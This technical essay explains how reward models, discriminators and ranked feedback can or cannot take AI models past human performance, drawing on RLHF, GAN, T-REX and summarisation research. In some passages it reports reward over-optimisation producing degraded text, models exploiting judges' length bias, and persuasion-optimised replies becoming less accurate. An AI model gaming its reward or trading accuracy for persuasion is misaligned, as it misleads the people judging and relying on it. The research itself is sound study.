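# Reward models and discriminators as the limit on surpassing human performance

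## What is the claim about reward models and human performance?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the quality of another model's outputs. Developers usually train it on people's choices between two attempts at the same task, then train the other model to earn high scores from it. A discriminator is a similar network that learns to distinguish two kinds of output, such as human from machine or better from worse. Training a model with either one gives it information about which of two attempts is better, which it would not get from copying examples. Researchers disagree about how far a model trained this way can surpass the people it learned from.

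In a short note from January 2023, *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, the programmer and writer Linus Lee claimed that once a model is near human level at a task, and developers have a discriminator or reward model for "better performance" at it, models "rapidly supersede human performance for that task". The discriminator or reward model could be built from human feedback or self-play (training against copies of itself). Lee observed that large networks readily beat people at whatever developers optimise them for directly. Image classifiers had reached human level or better, and even medium-sized language models were far better than people at predicting the next word of a text. Lee argued that the same models were not superhuman at being funny or at programming because nobody had trained them directly for those tasks. They had learned such skills only as far as the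 skills helped with prediction, and networks learn the easy parts of a task before the hard ones.

The claim has three parts: a near-human start, a signal and a speed. The start matters because this kind of training works on attempts the model actually makes. If a model never produces a half-decent proof, a judge of proofs has no good attempt to reward. The signal has to separate better attempts from worse ones, and for the model to keep improving, it has to do so even among attempts that no person would have made. Most of the difficulty is in meeting this requirement, but Lee describes the signal only loosely, as "some kind of discriminator or reward model". Lee doesn't define "rapidly" either, but suspected that superhuman reasoning, search and reading comprehension would bootstrap themselves from existing language models in 2023. That forecast is broader than the claim it rests on, because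 the claim concerns one task with its own signal and reasoning covers many tasks.

Lee's main evidence was "the original RLHF paper from OpenAI" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Lee gave no title, but the description best fits *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), in which hired labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones.

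### Language models, policies and reinforcement learning

Given the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says models are usually trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and documents. This training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly and does little else. When Lambert gave one such model the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

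Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Lambert's example is a thermostat that reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward whenever the room stays near the target. Over many episodes it learns a rule for when to heat, called its policy. A language model is also a policy if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took this view in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the starting policy. Unlike the thermostat, the language model gets no response from its surroundings between actions. It writes a whole answer and then receives a single score.

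A programmer can write the reward for a thermostat in a line of code, but nobody can do that for a good summary or a good joke. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) offered a way round this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, and asked which clip was better. From about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. One of their stated aims was to handle tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want without necessarily being able to demonstrate it. This makes Lee's claim plausible, because a person can judge which of two attempts is better without being able to do the task, as copying would require.

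### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers ask for choices rather than marks because people are bad at marks. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that their labellers struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. Something then has to turn choices into scores, and the standard tool is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

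P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.3, the difference is 0.9. Sigmoid(0.9) is about 0.71, so the model predicts that a judge will pick A about 71% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.3 would give the same prediction. Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. A 71% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 156 Elo points.

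Training runs this formula in reverse. The judges' choices are known and the scores are not. The network scores both outputs in a pair, and its loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the judge really made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.34 if the judge chose A and 1.24 if the judge chose B. In the second case, a larger update raises B's score and lowers A's. After training on many thousands of pairs, the network can score outputs that no judge has seen. As Lambert describes in *Lecture 2*, the network is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, instead of next-token probabilities, once the model has processed the whole answer. Developers typically go through the comparisons only once, because a second pass makes the network more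 likely to memorise them.

Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, not a law of nature. Its score doesn't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. A prediction of 71% could mean that every judge is somewhat unsure, or that 71% of judges are certain of A and the rest are certain of B. People also make mistakes at a steady rate, even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answered at random. Judges also disagree. When the researchers on Ziegler's team chose the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

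The formula does not cap scores at human level. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores to make the human-written summaries average zero, so any positive score is a prediction that labellers would prefer the summary to an average human one. Scores above zero may not remain accurate, because the reward model learned from comparisons of outputs that judges had seen.

### The RLHF objective and its penalty

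With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to score well on it, but they also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. In the standard form, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the same language model trained on demonstrations but not yet with reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two models are identical. If an answer has become ten times as probable, its log ratio is log 10, about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 its reward must be 0.23 points higher to justify the change.

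The penalty mainly keeps the policy from producing outputs that the reward model cannot score reliably. The judges compared text that resembled the reference model's, so the scores become less reliable as the policy drifts further from such text. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas reward alone would favour producing only one high-scoring type of answer. In some of Ziegler's experiments, the labellers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

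This protection has a price for anyone hoping to pass human level, and a little algebra shows it. The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

So the reward reweights answers the reference model could already produce. For example, if the reference model gives a brilliant answer once in a million tries, and that answer scores 5 while every other answer scores 0, the ideal policy with β at 1 gives it about once in 6,700 tries. Halving β raises that to about one in 46, but it also means trusting the reward model much further from the reference model's usual answers. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score. This expresses Lee's near-human start mathematically, since the reward signal has less to change when the reference model is better.

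### Where the signal can come from

Lee named human feedback and self-play. Developers now also use checkable outcomes and the model itself. These four sources differ in where the knowledge of what is "better" comes from.

The training signal can come from people's choices, usually through a reward model like the one above. In self-play, the rules of a game determine who wins, and the model plays against a copy or earlier version of itself, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo famously did. The same idea extends to work with a test anyone can rerun, such as a known answer to a sum, a unit test for code or a proof checker. These tests don't need pairs of attempts to compare, because each attempt passes or fails. A language model can also judge another model's answers or its own.

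Training practice has changed a lot since Lee wrote. Lambert describes the 2022 recipe as demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model. Since then, according to Lambert, computing effort has shifted towards checkable rewards, with training on long multi-step tasks following in 2026. Lambert adds that much of what is called human feedback now comes from AI.

### Surpassing which people?

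Lee wrote of "human performance" without saying whose. The phrase could refer to at least four groups: average people, the people who wrote the demonstrations, the people who judged the outputs, and the best experts. A model can outperform one of these groups and still do much worse than another.

Some proposals for measuring general intelligence compare systems with the average person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what share of them a system outperforms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise defines "human-level" as roughly the level of the median person. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems far above that level across nearly all tasks, which excludes a program that excels only at Go. The median is a very low bar for specialist work such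 as writing a compiler, which most adults cannot do at all.

Even within the same group of people, human scores depend on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 960 questions about images to people and to 20 models. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, got 67% right. When they saw the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, people got 81%. Thirteen of the models beat the first score, and six beat the second. Pay and effort matter too. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that the humans in well-known language benchmarks were often crowdworkers, who earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one task. In chess, by contrast, IBM's Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov, then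 the world champion.

The demonstrators are the natural standard of human performance for Lee's claim, because the model starts near human level by copying them. Lee's own evidence also uses this comparison, since OpenAI's model beat summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. That is a real result, but still some way from the "superhuman reasoning" of the forecast.

If labellers prefer a model's summaries to other people's, that does not show that the model writes better than the labellers. To test that, the labellers would have to write summaries too. Their preferences can also be misleading. In Ziegler's study, labellers preferred the model's news summaries to human-written ones, but not to those from a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The model mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying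 as a quick check for accuracy.

"Expert" also covers a wide range of ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a scale from Morris and colleagues with thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and reserves "superhuman" for systems that exceed everyone. In practice, testers use the experts they can hire. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluator METR used professionals with about five years' experience on average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, sets a higher standard. It used 24 experienced researchers, at least two per task, and took the best attempt on each task as the standard, though this is still only the best of a few people working under a time limit. Once a system outperforms the strongest human, there is no one left to compare it with, and *Evaluating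 AI Evaluation* (2024) finds no fully satisfactory way to assess a system that outperforms humanity's collective efforts at a task.

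## Why does copying people tend to stop near human level?

A language model learns to copy people by maximum likelihood, meaning that training adjusts it to give the highest possible probability to what people wrote. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and does not measure quality. Suppose that in a chess position 60% of players find a good move and the other 40% make the same blunder. A model that gives the two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A stronger model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.85, so training on these games would make it play worse by raising the probability of the blunder that 40% of players made.

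Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence*. They considered a model that has unlimited data, can fit any pattern, and trains on the answers of a group of experts, who each supply an equal share of the answers to the same questions. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the experts do. Its average score is then the average of their scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. If three experts average 50, 60 and 70 points, the model averages 60. The proof assumes that every expert answers every kind of question equally often, and Zhang and colleagues left open what happens when this isn't true.

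Lee observes that language models are far better than people at predicting the next word. This is consistent with the claim that copying people tends to stop near human level, because a model that predicted human text perfectly would also predict people's mistakes.

### Why a discriminator has the same limit

One could try to do better by replacing the fixed loss with a trained judge. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images. A discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that image x is real. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. The same method works for text, with human writing in place of real images.

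The discriminator trains to maximise

average of log D(x) over human outputs + average of log(1 − D(x)) over model outputs

Let p_human(x) and p_model(x) be the probabilities that a person and the model produce x. Each possible output x then contributes

p_human(x) × log D(x) + p_model(x) × log(1 − D(x))

An ideal discriminator can choose D separately for each x, so it is enough to maximise this one expression. Its derivative with respect to D is p_human/D − p_model/(1 − D). Setting that to zero gives p_human × (1 − D) = p_model × D, and therefore

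D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_model(x))

The formula depends only on how often people and the model produce x. An answer that people give three times as often as the model does scores 0.75, however good or bad it is. If people give an excellent answer once in a million tries and the model gives it once in a thousand, it scores about 0.001, and training then makes the generator produce it less often. This kind of discriminator therefore works against a model that has started to do something better than people do.

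Once the model matches people, p_human and p_model are equal and D(x) is 1/2 for every x, so all answers earn the same reward. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that matching the two distributions is the generator's only optimum. Against the best possible discriminator, the generator's loss is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. This divergence measures how much the distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

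The proof that a generator will match its training data assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out, developers approximate that optimum by training on a finite set of examples. The resulting errors can keep the generator from fully matching the data or push it away in some other direction, but nothing makes them tend towards better work.

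### Adversarial imitation in robots and language models

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to behaviour. Their discriminator estimates whether a pairing of situation and action came from the expert or from the policy, and the policy earns more reward for actions that look like the expert's. This helps with a weakness of plain copying. When a policy only copies, small errors lead it into situations the expert never met, where it has no examples to follow and makes larger errors.

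Ho and Ermon tested adversarial imitation on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were programs they had already trained on the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, plain copying never got past 60% of the expert's performance, while adversarial imitation reached the expert's level with every amount of data they tried. On the other harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70%. These results show that the policy copies more faithfully, but the method's stated target is still to match how often the expert meets each situation and takes each action. When the policy reaches that target, the discriminator outputs 1/2 again.

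For language models, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a related method called SPIN. It starts with a model that has already trained on demonstrations, and repeats a short loop:

- The current model writes its own answer to each prompt in the demonstration data.
- A new copy trains to favour the demonstration over the current model's answer, with the change in each answer's log probability serving as its score.
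- The new copy replaces the current model.

Chen and colleagues call this self-play, but either player can win a game of Go, whereas in SPIN the demonstration always counts as the winner. They showed that the ideal update gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p_old(y) × (p_data(y) / p_old(y))^(1/λ)

Here p_old is the current model, p_data is the distribution of the demonstrations, and λ limits the size of each step, much as β does in RLHF. With λ at 1, p_old cancels and the new model equals p_data after one round. With a larger λ, the model approaches p_data more gradually. Once p_old equals p_data, the ratio is 1 and the update no longer changes the model.

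The results roughly matched the formula. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains then shrank towards zero. The original model had evidently not learned everything it could from its demonstrations, although further rounds of ordinary copying added no more than about one point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human data "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the result. In their experiment, the ceiling was not human performance, because the demonstrations were dialogues generated with OpenAI's models.

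In a more recent method, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov trained one language model as both a policy, which reasons through a question and answers it, and a critic, which reasons about that answer and an expert's. The critic either picks which answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns its full reward when the critic picks the policy's answer. They used pairs because a critic that judges single answers ends up guessing at random as the policy approaches the expert, which made training unstable in their tests.

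The tie option makes the vanishing signal easier to handle. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so declaring a tie had the higher expected reward whenever its chance of picking correctly was below 55%. After about 150 training steps, it declared ties on around 70% of pairs. A tie gives the policy the same reward whatever it wrote, just as an output of 1/2 does.

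The method beat plain copying by a wide margin but did not exceed its experts. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the model's poems with published ones from the Poetry Foundation. The 7-billion-parameter model won 25% of the time, up from 5.9% with plain copying, where equal quality would give about 50%. The win rate rose with model size, so a larger model might come closer. On a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24 from four given numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 54.4% when trained with the critic and 57.7% when trained on a checkable reward. The expert, GPT-5, had solved every puzzle in the set because the researchers discarded the ones it failed. On harder mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with the critic and 66.2% with a checkable reward.

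A stronger critic would not remove the limit, because the critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's poem. If the policy wrote a better poem than the expert, it would still lose the comparison.

### When a copy outplays the people it copied

The proof by Zhang and colleagues applies to a model that gives each answer as often as its experts do. A developer can easily change this with temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable options. At a temperature of 1, the model follows its learned probabilities exactly, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable option. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the people in the training data.

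A model that copies many people can score much higher than any of them if it is sampled at low temperature, because it then picks their most common answer, as a vote would. Suppose ten people take a multiple-choice test on ten subjects, with four options per question. Each knows one subject perfectly and guesses on the rest, so each scores 32.5% on average. A model that copies them all assigns a probability of 32.5% to the right answer on every question and 22.5% to each wrong answer. At temperature 1 it also scores 32.5% on average, but at a temperature near 0 it gets everything right.

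Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess. They trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated below a set maximum. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they were trained on.

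Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on an average move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data had too little variety. The games of stronger players did contain a narrower range of moves in common positions. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but 1500-rated players fall short of 2000-rated ones because they lack knowledge, and they tend to lack the same knowledge.

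A low temperature helps only when the best move is already the most common one. If 60% of players make the same blunder, a low temperature makes the model play it every time. The gain also comes only once, because a model that always plays its top choice has no random errors left to remove. Even the improved models were weak. The one trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, roughly 100 points below Stockfish's easiest setting. Zhang and colleagues say the effect offers no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised.

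### What a ranking adds

A training signal that favors better outputs over worse ones remains after the model matches people. Suppose a model plays exactly as people do in the earlier chess position, where 60% of players find the good move. A discriminator trained to tell human from machine outputs 1/2 for both moves. A reward model trained to tell better from worse might score the good move 1 and the blunder 0. By the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, the probability of the good move then rises from 60% to 80% with β at 1, and to 92% with β at 0.5.

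*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed how much a ranking can add to a set of poor demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour. Most earlier methods looked for a reward that made the demonstrator appear close to optimal, which tied the result to the demonstrator's level. It also left the problem badly underdetermined, since any behaviour is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. Ranking the demonstrations rules out that solution, because a reward of zero everywhere would score them all equally.

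Their method, T-REX, trains a network on demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The network scores each moment of play and adds up the scores, and it is trained on pairs of clips with the same Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models. A new policy then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted score. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations per game, recorded from partly trained game-playing programs, and hid the on-screen score from the network. The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221, while a policy that copied the same 12 demonstrations averaged 13. The only extra information T-REX had was the ranking, which for 12 demonstrations amounts to about 29 bits.

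Brown and colleagues also tried five games with demonstrations from human novices, ranked by their game scores:

| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX average |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The two failures are maze games in which a player has to balance several aims. T-REX also scored zero on Hero, a similar game, where the best demonstration by a program had scored 13,235. So a ranking gives the network a direction for improvement, but the network still has to infer what made the better attempts better. The policy can score well even when the network gets this wrong. When T-REX learned Q*bert from programs' demonstrations, the learned reward predicted true scores poorly for play better than the demonstrations. The policy still scored about 40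 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed.

Beating these demonstrators also didn't require a high score. In Seaquest, T-REX averaged 747 and the best demonstration scored 600, but Brown and colleagues note that an earlier project on the same game had used a demonstration that scored 101,120.

T-REX did not need fully accurate rankings. Hired workers watched pairs of the programs' games and chose the better one, without having to play themselves. Their majority choices agreed with the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

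## How can human judgments take a model past the people who gave them?

T-REX often beat its best demonstration using judgments from people who only watched pairs of games and chose the better one. People can improve a model this way partly because judging work is often easier than producing it. A reward model also averages out many of the individual judges' mistakes, and selecting the good outputs that a policy produces occasionally makes it produce them regularly.

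### Is judging really easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while at OpenAI, Jan Leike argued that judging work is usually easier than doing it. Leike also co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Football spectators can tell which side is winning, though almost none of them could play at that level. People can compare smartphones they could never build. Most computer scientists also believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for a large class of problems a solution is quick to check but slow to find.

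Leike also estimates that a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet review committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which may not be a good one.

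Leike acknowledges that some tasks are harder to evaluate than to do. Signing your name is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. Work designed to fool the judge may also be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

John Wentworth, who also writes about AI alignment, thinks most products have hidden flaws. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects that close research into household items such as a keyboard, water bottle, carpet or fridge would usually reveal faults that make life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Similarly, Wentworth says a customer who receives a large chunk of code from a contractor cannot easily check that it has no security holes.

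Software can also be easier to check than to write. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check whether it works. This is compatible with the earlier example because the two concern different properties of the code. Assistance can also make a hard property easier to judge. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike notes that confirming a bug is much easier once somebody has pointed it out.

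One reply to Wentworth was that buyers don't need to find every fault. They have limited time to choose a fridge but still end up with a better one than they could build. This seems right, and a training signal can be even less thorough. It only has to favour the better of two attempts more often than the worse one, without anyone certifying that either is free of faults.

Wentworth's objection still matters for what the model learns. A quality that judges don't notice gets no reward, so training doesn't push the model to improve it, and will make it worse wherever it conflicts with a quality they do notice. Judges can protect themselves by rejecting anything they can't follow, but then the model gets no reward for excellent work they can't understand, which limits how much their judgments can improve it.

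### What pooling adds to one judge

Suppose each judge picks the better of two answers 67% of the time and the judges' mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three judges is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right about 86% of the time.

A reward model can get some of this benefit even when only one person judges each pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but many comparisons bear on the same question, such as how much a missing detail matters, so one mistaken label has little effect on what the model learns. On pairs that several people had judged, they found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have reached 81% if the labellers' errors had been independent and the researchers always right, but the researchers agreed with one another only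 73% of the time.

Pooling judgments removes only the mistakes that differ between judges. If most judges overrate long summaries, collecting more labels teaches the reward model to overrate them too. The reward model can even exaggerate the bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people to choose between the original and edited versions. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

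In this experiment, the reward model was about as good as one labeller. On one set of Reddit summaries, it agreed with the researchers 78.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a single labeller and 84.4% for a panel of at least three. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while they agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. So pooling judgments alone does not explain how the policy beat human-written summaries.

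### Picking the best of sixteen

A mediocre judge can still produce a large improvement if it has many attempts to choose from. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the judge gives each answer a score that also follows one. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. For two answers drawn at random, the chance that the judge prefers the better one is

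agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A judge who is right 67% of the time therefore has a ρ of sin(0.17π), or about 0.51.

Now let the model write 16 answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The judge's favourite is that far above the mean in score, but only a fraction ρ of the advantage carries over to quality:

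gain in quality = 0.51 × 1.77 ≈ 0.90 standard deviations

If the model began as a perfect copy of people, its answers would vary in quality just as theirs do. A gain of 0.90 standard deviations would put the average chosen answer at about the 82nd percentile of human answers, up from the 50th. The chosen answer would beat a randomly picked human answer about three times in four, even though the judge gets a third of all comparisons wrong.

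Sampling more answers increases the gain, but slowly. With the same judge, best-of-64 gains about 1.2 standard deviations and best-of-1,000 about 1.65. A perfect judge gains more than that from only 16 answers. The gain also depends on how much the answers vary in quality, because choosing among equally good answers gains nothing.

The 67% in this example matches how often Stiennon's labellers agreed with one another about news summaries. If two labellers' mistakes are independent, they agree with each other less often than either agrees with the truth. Each labeller would then be right about 75% of the time, and best-of-16 would gain about 1.26 standard deviations. If they make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy and the gain is smaller.

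Best-of-n generates and scores n answers every time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation during training instead, making high-scoring answers more probable. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers rated their summaries about equally, but reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

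Training improves the policy's ordinary answers, and developers can then collect new comparisons and repeat the process. But the better answers may be harder to tell apart. Stiennon's labellers agreed with one another about 69% to 71% of the time on summaries from models trained only by copying, and about 60% of the time, give or take about 6 points, on summaries from the larger model trained with human feedback. At 60% agreement, ρ is about 0.31 and best-of-16 gains only 0.55 standard deviations.

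### Summaries that beat their authors' own

The 2020 summarisation experiment was the first strong demonstration of these mechanisms in a language model. Stiennon and colleagues started with 123,169 Reddit posts, about two thirds of them about relationships, each with a short summary by its author headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They trained models to imitate these summaries, then had labellers compare pairs of summaries from people and various models, eventually collecting 64,832 comparisons.

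OpenAI's researchers took unusual care over the labels because labellers in the earlier study by Ziegler's team had often liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. Researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

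Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to copy the authors, 43% of the time. Training on human comparisons took the smaller model past the authors' level, while extra capacity only brought the larger one close to it, as the previous section's account of copying would predict.

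The 6.7-billion-parameter version won about 70% of the time, but length explained part of that. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models had learned to write close to the limit of 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the summaries' sources and lengths, then used it to calculate the result for summaries of equal length. The larger summarizer still won about 65% of the time. In separate ratings, labellers gave its summaries 7 out of 7 in 45% of cases, compared with 23% for the human-written ones.

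"Better than human" here means better than what Reddit users wrote about their own posts. Those users had no reason to write for someone who could see only the summary, but the labellers judged each summary by how well it served such a reader. In the published reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer described such reference summaries as usually noisy. OpenAI concluded that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance", because the human summaries were not the best that people could write. It also did not pay labellers to write careful summaries for a model to copy, so the experiment does not show how well a model would have done if the same money had been spent on better demonstrations.

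The human-written summaries in a standard news dataset set a low bar. Labellers gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of each article. Many of the human summaries were highlights written for readers who had already seen the headline, and some added facts that were not in the article. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 5.25 without any training on news summaries, and its summaries were only about half as long.

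Measuring similarity to human work is of little use for improving a model that already beats that work. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that only imitated human summaries, but about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on those from the model trained with human feedback. The reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

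Optimising against the reward model improved the summaries only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation labellers liked them less, even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Asked to summarise a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, one over-optimised policy began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Researchers have since fitted mathematical laws to the way quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases.

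According to OpenAI, the best summaries in this series had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. Optimisation therefore stopped helping near the top of the human range. That is still a large gain over the average author, and it fits the idea that selection makes rare good outputs common. It is much weaker evidence that the model could write summaries of a kind no person had written.

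### Copying persuasive conversations or choosing persuasive replies

A later experiment directly compared copying with choosing. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on AI persuasion with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked to a language model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The paper measures persuasion as the difference, in points, between their final ratings and those of a control group.

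The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a model to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Participants supplied the training signal by reporting their opinions before and after the conversation, so they never had to judge which reply was better.

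Copying added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points on two open models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. Choosing with the reward model added 2.32 points. It raised the smaller model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

The difference may arise because a single conversation is poor evidence of skill. Some of the 9,000 conversations were probably included because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful from copying those. A reward model trained on many participants can partly separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the participant.

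Choosing helped much less with leading commercial models. Across two rounds of the experiment it added an average of 0.63 points, and in one round it added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. In the best-of-16 example, this corresponds to a smaller standard deviation.

Choosing also made the open models less accurate. The share of their factual claims rated accurate by a fact-checking model fell by 2.22 percentage points, whereas copying raised it by 4.89. The study found a similar trade-off when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence. It became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

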